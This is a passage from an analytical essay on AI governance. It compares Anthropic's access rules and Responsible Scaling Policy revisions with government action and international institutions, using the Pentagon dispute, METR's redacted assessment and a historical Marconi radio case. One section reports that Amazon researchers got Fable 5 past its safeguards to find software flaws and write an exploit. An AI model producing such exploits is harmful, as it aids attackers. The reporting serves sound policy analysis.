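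The same reasoning separates two kinds of AI customer. A company that wants an assistant for drafting contracts can choose among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers, so its signature is decent evidence that it finds the terms acceptable. A bank that wanted Mythos in the spring of 2026 had no comparable alternative. The best public models were much worse at developing working attacks, and a bank that refused the terms would have left flaws in place for an attacker with a better tool to exploit. If the bank signed, that would have shown only that it preferred the terms to going without Mythos.

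A useful test is whether customers would accept the same terms if another developer offered an equally good model on different terms. The dispute over data retention came close to such a test. Anthropic compromised while OpenAI was offering looser terms, so some customers who had accepted the original rule evidently did not like it.

The consent argument is strongest for the rules that have the least effect. When equivalent models exist, applicants' consent to Anthropic's access rule is real, but the rule controls little because an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can go elsewhere. The rule controls much more when no equivalent exists, but applicants then have little choice about accepting it.

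A lack of alternatives does not void every agreement. A patient who needs an operation that only one surgeon can perform still consents to it, and Anthropic's sale to a bank may well be fair for the same reason. But the patient's consent to one operation does not entitle the surgeon to write the rules for surgery. Anthropic's terms also let the company withdraw access at its sole discretion, so customers are consenting in part to decisions that nobody has made yet.

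### The Pentagon's refusal

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was one customer with the power to reject Anthropic's terms. It began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It later asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down.

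The government could have ended its contracts with Anthropic and bought from someone else, but it went much further. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the record justifying them "slim".

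The government relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, and the company challenged it in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

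In Washington, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

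The ruling therefore lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

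The judges were interpreting procurement law, and neither court decided who ought to set limits on military AI. The government has a serious argument that it should. Voters elected the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and weapons, and a supplier that forbids lawful uses puts its own judgement in place of theirs. Many people who approve of Anthropic's two limits would object if a different company refused to let the army use its software to defend an ally. Refusing to take part in mass surveillance easily passes the test of minimal moral acceptability, but that does not give a company authority over defence policy.

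Anthropic replies that it claimed no such authority. It declined to supply a product for two purposes, and the Pentagon remained free to find another supplier. On this view, the contractual limits bound only a party that accepted them. The reply is convincing as long as there are other suppliers, but it would be less convincing if one company's model were far ahead.

The government's process was also poor. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that the designation came first and the reasons later. Hegseth signed the formal determination four days after he announced the result. In Scharpf's and Schmidt's terms, the government had strong input legitimacy because it was elected, but it damaged its claim through bad throughput, or poor process. Still, Anthropic could challenge the decision before independent judges, and it won one of its two cases. By comparison,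 an applicant that Anthropic turns away from Mythos can apply again after seven days.

### The case against a body of states

Giving the decision to an international body would take it away from both Anthropic and the Pentagon. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A body with one vote for each state would include many governments that were not freely elected. Buchanan and Keohane argue that such governments cannot give an institution legitimacy because they have none themselves. In a separate argument about institutions that persistently perform badly, they cite the UN Commission on Human Rights, which had lost its credibility because notorious abusers sat on it. Libya chaired it in 2003. A proposal to ban the use of frontier models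 for mass surveillance would need votes from states that practise it.

Equal votes are also hard to defend when states have very different stakes. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, examines this problem in the work of the philosopher Thomas Christiano. Christiano's own principles would make a law illegitimate if states passed it with equal votes but unequal stakes. Lefkowitz sees an advantage in voluntary arrangements, since a state with a great deal to lose can stay out. The drawback for AI is that the United States, where the leading developers are, could stay out too.

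Large members can get their way even when all members are formally equal. The World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors. In the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons, according to research by Randall Stone that Buchanan and Keohane cite. Companies can also gain influence. Critics of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI complained that its drafters gave industry better access than they gave civil society groups.

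An international body is also distant from the citizens it acts for. A British citizen votes for an MP, Parliament supports a government, ministers appoint a delegate, and the delegate helps supervise officials in another country who make most of the detailed decisions. Each step is proper, but the citizen is left with almost no real influence. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food, shows what officials can overlook at that distance. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and the UN bodies in charge did not follow their own oversight procedures.

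International bodies are often slow too. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations. Even the EU, which has far stronger powers over its members than a UN agency, had trouble keeping its AI Act on schedule. By early 2025 only three of its 27 members had designated both national authorities the Act requires, and the technical standards were repeatedly late.

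Even so, a small country is no better off outside a multilateral body. Buchanan and Keohane point out that weak states have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from the same states acting alone. They also identify a flaw in rule by a single democracy, which answers to its own citizens and can disregard foreigners. The June 2026 order that cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is a clear example. A bank in Frankfurt had no vote in the American election, no part in the discussion and no contract with the US government, but Germany would at least have been present in a multilateral body.

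The strength of an international body's claim therefore depends largely on who its members are and how their votes are counted. A body of rights-respecting democracies, or one that weighted votes by population or exposure to risk, would avoid some of these objections but raise others. A body of democracies, for example, would be criticized for excluding China.

### Two papers from 2026

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) grades six existing arrangements on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing, and gives a body of states much better marks than the companies. It assesses whether those in charge justify their decisions publicly (legitimacy), whether an independent forum can question and punish them (accountability), and whether outsiders can correct or halt the system (corrigibility). It also assesses whether affected people can contest decisions (non-domination),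 whether authority sits at the right level (subsidiarity), and whether the arrangement would survive the failure of one part (resilience).

| Criterion | IAEA nuclear safeguards | FDA rules for AI medical devices | EU AI Act | Sentencing software in US courts | UK AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
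| Accountability | Strong | Strong | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

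The IAEA scores higher than the voluntary commitments on five criteria and the same on the sixth. But it regulates nuclear material, which inspectors can measure, and Rost stresses that nobody can measure an AI model's abilities this way. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. An international body for AI may therefore not earn the IAEA's high mark for accountability.

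Rost acknowledges that he devised the framework and assigned all 36 grades himself, and he offers the results as hypotheses for other raters to check. He also concedes that he cannot tell from six cases whether voluntary commitments do badly because they are voluntary or because the models are so capable.

Some of the grades are questionable even by the paper's own standards. The paper makes legitimacy depend on public justification, yet it rates the IAEA "adequate" largely because states consented to it, which Buchanan and Keohane would not accept as sufficient. The EU AI Act gets a lower mark, although Rost calls it the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world. Rost's claim in April that no institution could compel a frontier developer to withdraw a deployment is also out of date, because the US government did so two months later.

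The low marks for companies seem sounder because a different method leads to a similar result. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats legitimacy as people's belief that power is rightful. He proposes that institutions the public already accepts should make the important rules (integration), that rules and reasons should take a form local people understand (familiarity), and that anyone affected should get an impartial review (contestation).

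Abiri argues from the history of social media, where platforms gave people new ways to speak and organise but still faced a crisis over their right to govern users. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what users may post. Abiri thinks the board can make Meta's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power to make them. An appeals panel at Anthropic would presumably have the same limitation. Abiri's principles do not obviously favour a multilateral body either. They fit a national parliament better, because few people regard a UN agency as the place where their community makes its rules.

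Abiri's account depends on what people believe, and the evidence on that comes mostly from outside AI. He relies on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people obey authorities partly because they think the procedures are proper, even when a decision goes against them. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), a survey experiment by Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg in four countries, found that both procedure and performance affected how legitimate people considered an organisation. More of an organisation's qualities mattered in economic governance than in security or climate policy. The study didn't include an AI body, and people may judge a body differently when its subject is new to them. Still, the result suggests that performance alone is unlikely to be enough for a company, and that a fair voting procedure is unlikely to excuse an international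 body's poor work.

### METR's assessment and the redactions

Accountability requires information, and in 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, more of it than any developer had given an outside evaluator before. METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, from August to October. They saw internal forecasts, benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, and they interviewed researchers.

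On 5 November, METR reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

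Companies rarely invite a finding like that, and METR had already shown that it would publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models.

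Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's explanation, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could freely state its overall conclusions on risk and list which important evidence it was able to discuss. Readers could not examine the rest, so they had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so outside experts might have read it differently.

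Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The first reason serves the company. The second deserves more weight, because if METR is right about the danger of rapid acceleration, full publication could make it worse. An international body would have the same reason to keep such details out of its public reports.

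Neither reason rules out showing the evidence to a few people in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that had called for the AI bill, asked Anthropic in November for the full report. The company refused in its reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

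Buchanan and Keohane argue that outsiders who cannot judge how well an institution does its job, as is often the case, can still tell whether it withholds the information they would need to judge. If it does so persistently, they should presume that it is illegitimate. Anthropic's one set of redactions, made after METR had unusually wide access, does not yet amount to persistent withholding. A second refusal, to a parliamentary committee that had offered confidentiality, would be harder to excuse, because Anthropic could no longer cite the risk of publication and would have to argue that it could not trust the committee with the material.

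Even with the full report, Byrne's committee would have only part of what accountability requires, because it could question and embarrass Anthropic but could not order it to slow down. METR can only publish. A treaty could give a multilateral body a right to the evidence, so it would not have to negotiate redactions with the company. Its members would then have to decide which of them could see the evidence, because some would have their own AI developers that could use it.

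## Which lasts longer, a company's standard or an international institution?

International institutions generally last longer than companies' standards. This matters because a right to see a developer's evidence is of little use if it lapses when a new chief executive takes over or a member state changes its government. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years and dropped its best-known promise in the process. But roughly two in five of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist, and many of the rest do very little. A company can also fix a faulty rule in weeks, while most international bodies take years.

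A standard can lose force because of commercial pressure, new leaders, an order from a company's home state (or a powerful member of an international body), or the loss of a technical lead.

### Commercial pressure

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its policy since 2023. The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and a comparison in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

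| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped | When rivals could change Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First set of if-then promises | – | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed test methods | If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
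| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | As in 2.0 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months; a public roadmap of safety goals | The promise to pause; protection against theft by the most capable states became a recommendation to the industry | Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
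| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust can demand an outside review; the company must disclose that it has redacted a report | At least 200 employees, rather than all regular-clearance staff, see the unredacted reports | As in 3.0 |

Some of the loosening followed problems with compliance. In its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that in the first year it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Version 2.0 then doubled the interval between tests. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is plausible, but no outsider had to agree to the change. Version 2.2 took effect in the same month that Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the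 risk, because misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around the safeguards.

Before version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic promised strong future safeguards but could lower them if a rival did without. Now it promises to keep the safeguards it has and to add the most demanding ones only under certain conditions. If Anthropic is about to build a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause but doesn't promise one, though this is probably the situation in which the public would most want a promise.

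Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, so thresholds were weak evidence to put before governments. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considered its own top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

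Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to accept most of this. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that the prospect of a costly pause gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives more weight to the people who had relied on the old promise, and argues that breaking it makes later agreements between laboratories and governments harder. Both points seem right. An honest weak promise is better than a strong one that the company would abandon under pressure, but a regulator in another country still can't plan around a weak promise.

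OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their frameworks conditional on what rivals did before Anthropic published version 3.0. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels and allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, leaving it to its usage rules. The new version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

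Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because one company's safeguards protect society much less if others lack them. The same version of its framework added recommended security levels for each dangerous capability, and the next, in September 2025, extended safety reviews to some models used only internally. All three companies therefore added procedures and reports while making their most expensive duties depend on what the others did.

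Promises of this kind can be stable if each company can see that the others are keeping theirs, but at present companies mostly can't. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its conditions applies, and a company that is unsure about its rivals has a commercial reason to assume they are breaking their promises. An outside body that verified safeguards at every developer would strengthen the promises, even if it wrote no rules.

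Companies also tighten their rules under competition. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that the practice has fallen short of the pledge because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

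On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. He recommended a general wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The gap is a rough measure of the effect of commercial pressure, since Anthropic, acting alone, was willing to wait less than a quarter as long as its chief executive thought wise for everyone. But it also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

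The first serious test of the rewritten policy came in the same month. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, passing a threshold without the required safeguards would have meant a pause, unless Anthropic used its exception for careless rivals. Under version 3.4, it leads to a list of company plans, including ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work and an outside review of the next Risk Report. In July, Anthropic had narrowed this threshold to exclude a steady overall pace of progress, even one that depended heavily on AI. It still declared the threshold met four months later, which counts in favour of the new system, since the company now loses less by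 admitting it.

### New leaders

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. These procedures would survive a change of chief executive, but a new board could rewrite them. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which gives more investors a say in who sits on the board.

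New staff have already influenced the company's standard. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, though he had helped develop the general idea of such policies in 2023. He thought binding the company to specific future actions had been a mistake.

OpenAI's promise to one of its research teams is a clearer example of a commitment that failed around a change of leaders. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share, so the promise was already failing before the leaders left.

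A change of government tested the commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple joined a year later. Their promises included letting experts attack their models before release, protecting model weights, labeling AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The companies' commitments had never been law, so he had nothing to repeal, and no agency was responsible for checking them.

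In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

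These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company that guards its weights well without disclosing how would score zero, and silence is easier to defend on security than on any other subject. The study also did not compare what the companies did with what they would have done without the commitments. In an earlier review, in July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories for their own accounts. It found progress on testing and on watermarks for AI-generated content, but little meaningful change in transparency or accountability. Neither method can show that a company kept a promise it does not talk about, which is a serious weakness in a standard enforced through reputation.

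### The eighteen days in June

A company's home state can override an access rule it disagrees with, as happened in June 2026 when an order closed Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, after US and British government testers helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

The directive barring foreign nationals arrived on Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic shut both models down for everyone the same day. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute, and said the directive did not follow such a process.

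Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them succeeded, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much smaller Haiku 4.5. If those tests are sound, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though.

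Other explanations for the suspension circulated. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two: that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that it was still quarreling with the Pentagon. Customers had no way to tell which explanation was right, so they could not predict how long the suspension would last or what would end it.

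The government restored access to Anthropic's models in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic still had to coordinate with Washington before extending Mythos 5 to its wider group of foreign partners.

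Anthropic's rules were different afterwards. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power to help test them, and share advance copies of its threat reports. Washington gained a larger part in Anthropic's evaluation norms without a new law, and Anthropic hoped the arrangement would become the basis of rules for the whole industry. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

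The episode exposed foreign users' dependence, which ordinary contracts do little to reduce. Solicitors Journal, citing a Queen Mary University of London study of AI suppliers' standard terms, reports that these often class a government order as an event beyond the supplier's control. The supplier is then freed from providing the service, but the customer usually still has to pay. Large customers can negotiate better terms, such as a fee reduction or a right to leave. Even a US company could not rely on its nationality alone because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned, foreign employees may use a model indirectly through internal tools.

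Froman compares American control over frontier models to Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. He writes that foreign users must choose between models they could lose at any time and somewhat less capable domestic or open models, which are largely Chinese. The European Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that month to reduce such dependence. Britain had recently started a fund for its own AI companies, but neither measure could supply an equivalent model by the end of June.

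A leading developer's control may not last. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because the software became freely available worldwide. Control is easier today because developers run the leading models on their own servers, but only until open models catch up.

The order would have affected a treaty body too. Testers from most of its member states would have been foreign nationals, so the order as written would have cut them off from both models along with everyone else. An international institution can keep its charter, staff and budget and still lose access to the models it tests. To protect that access, it would need a commitment from the United States, preferably in American law, that export controls do not apply to its testers.

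### Losing the technical lead

Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Losing that lead would probably also weaken its influence on other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible practices spread because good recruits, and sometimes customers, prefer the company that has them. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that staying ahead also accelerates the field. A developer that wants its safety rules to last therefore has a reason to build more capable models faster, which increases the risk the rules are meant to control.

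Parts of Anthropic's standard could last even if the company lost its lead. If it fell to third place, California's law would still require a published framework, and METR could use the same testing methods with whichever company took the lead. But Anthropic's access rule would lose most of its effect.

An international body doesn't need a commercial lead to keep its authority, but it can still fall behind technically. If its experts don't understand the newest models, governments will turn to the developers for advice, and the body will be approving rules that others have written.

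### How often international organisations die

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) examined 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2015 and found that about 39% had ceased to exist. Political scientists had long assumed that such organisations almost never disappear. Her *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021) combined such data with case studies and found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of their disappearance. Organisations that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure were the most likely to succumb.

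This is still a much better record than that of any frontier safety framework, but the comparison is not quite fair because it compares how long organisations last with how long documents last. Companies also outlive most of their policies, and international organisations often replace their rules. An organisation's closure is not always a failure, either. The League of Nations dissolved itself in 1946 and passed many of its functions to the United Nations.

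For anyone designing an AI body, the reasons international institutions die are more useful than the overall death rate. Such a body would start out new. If its founders limited it to a few like-minded democracies, it would be small as well, and if they avoided a permanent secretariat to save money, it would have all three weaknesses. AI is also likely to produce shocks, such as a major cyberattack or a sudden jump in capability.

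An international organisation can survive without doing its job. Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), classified international economic organisations, many of them regional trade bodies, by what they did rather than by whether they existed on paper. About 90% were still operating, but only about 52% were what she called alive, meaning that they made progress towards their goals. She called the other 38% zombies because they operated without such progress. About 10% of the organisations were dead.

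Gray found a much lower share of deaths than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did, partly because she studied a narrower type of organisation over a shorter period, after the Second World War. This is also why her 38% may not apply to a technical or security body. Her explanation, that organisations stayed alive when they could attract good staff and let them work with some independence, is probably still relevant. An AI body would compete for evaluators with companies that pay far more than the United Nations does.

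Powerful members strain an international body much as a home state strains a company. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and came back in 2023. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO survived each change of American policy, and in 2021, while the United States was outside, it adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. But UNESCO's survival did not give the recommendation any influence over the United States, where the leading developers are.

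An international institution can lose an important function and still survive, as the World Trade Organization has. Its Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. The treaties remain in force and members still meet, but a government that loses a trade dispute can keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody can hear.

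Commercial pressure reaches international bodies through their members. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with visa restrictions and extra port fees, and in October members voted 57 to 49 to postpone adoption for a year. A company can change its own standard alone if it becomes costly, whereas opponents of the shipping charge had to win a public vote, which made the pressure visible but did not stop it from working.

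### Revising a rule in time

A rule that nobody can change may be stable and still become useless. For example, the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which set safety standards for merchant ships, could be amended only after two thirds of its parties had accepted the change. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

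The 1974 version reversed the default, so a government that does nothing now counts as agreeing to an amendment to the technical rules. The amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. This procedure, called tacit acceptance, keeps the treaty stable while its technical annexes change.

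Even by tacit acceptance, amending international shipping rules normally takes at least 18 months, with a year for objections and six months before the amendment applies. In the 18 months to July 2026, Anthropic issued seven versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An international AI body that amended its thresholds that slowly would be regulating models that most customers had stopped using. To avoid this, it would have to keep the slow procedure for basic duties, such as giving testers access, and let a technical committee change the tests and thresholds within weeks.

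Whoever can quickly tighten a rule can usually weaken it just as quickly. Anthropic used the same power to revise its rules both to give its trust a right to demand outside reviews and to drop its promise to pause. A treaty could let the committee tighten a threshold at once but require a vote of the member states and a published reason before it loosened one. Companies would object that some rules turn out to be stricter than necessary, as Anthropic says of its early requirements, and member states would sometimes have to vote on a change that everyone agreed was harmless.

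## How did governments end Marconi's rules on wireless access?

In the early days of radio, then called wireless telegraphy, the Marconi Company was the leading supplier of radio equipment to ships. Except in emergencies, it did not let its stations exchange messages with ships that used a rival's equipment. Governments took ten years to end this rule. An international convention outlawed the practice at coastal stations in 1906, and a second outlawed it between ships in 1912. This is a case of displacement, because states overrode the company's rule with their own. But they did so largely through national licences, and Britain, the company's home state, had obtained the company's consent in advance.

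### Marconi's business

Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor, founded the company in Britain in 1897. It leased its wireless sets to shipping lines instead of selling them, and it supplied the operators, who took orders from the company. Leasing helped it avoid the British Post Office's monopoly on carrying telegrams for money, since it could argue that messages passed only within its own organisation. It also built coastal stations, twelve of them at its own expense before British law required a licence.

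Contracts extended the rule to stations that the company did not own. In 1901 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, agreed to use only Marconi equipment in its coastal signal stations and to ignore ships with other systems. The Italian government also signed contracts with Marconi. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), the US Navy turned down the company's "monopolistic tenders". It later used equipment from several makers.

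A shipowner who chose a radio set from one of Marconi's rivals could get no answer on some of the busiest coasts. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1906), an MP said he knew of two firms that wanted to install a system they thought better but could not, because the only practical stations on the British coast would not have answered their ships.

The company defended its rule on two main grounds. First, it regarded all rival sets as infringing its patents, and its lawyers advised that routinely exchanging messages with infringers would weaken its case in court. Second, it had spent much of its £750,000 capital on building an organisation, while most competitors only made equipment. Its American president, the former US attorney general John Griggs, complained of "an enforced partnership" to which Marconi contributed everything and the German manufacturers nothing.

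The patent argument was the weaker of the two. Rivals insisted that their systems did not infringe Marconi's patents, and British officials doubted that a ship signalling with its own apparatus was using Marconi's invention. The British government's law officers accepted that answering such ships voluntarily could harm the company in court. But they advised that answering would not harm it if the government made this a condition of the company's licence and the company sued infringers promptly.

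The argument about cost was better, because a rival's customers would be using stations that Marconi had paid for. But a fee could solve that problem, and Britain proposed one.

The company's supporters also said that different systems could not work together reliably. But the US Navy told the 1906 conference that it was using eight systems at once in its ships and coastal stations, and was satisfied with the results.

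### From the *Deutschland* to the first conference

In March 1902 Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, was sailing home from the United States on the liner *Deutschland* and tried to send President Theodore Roosevelt a message of thanks. The ship had a German wireless set, and the Marconi stations on the Nantucket lightship and at the Lizard in Cornwall refused the message. Germany then invited other governments to a conference.

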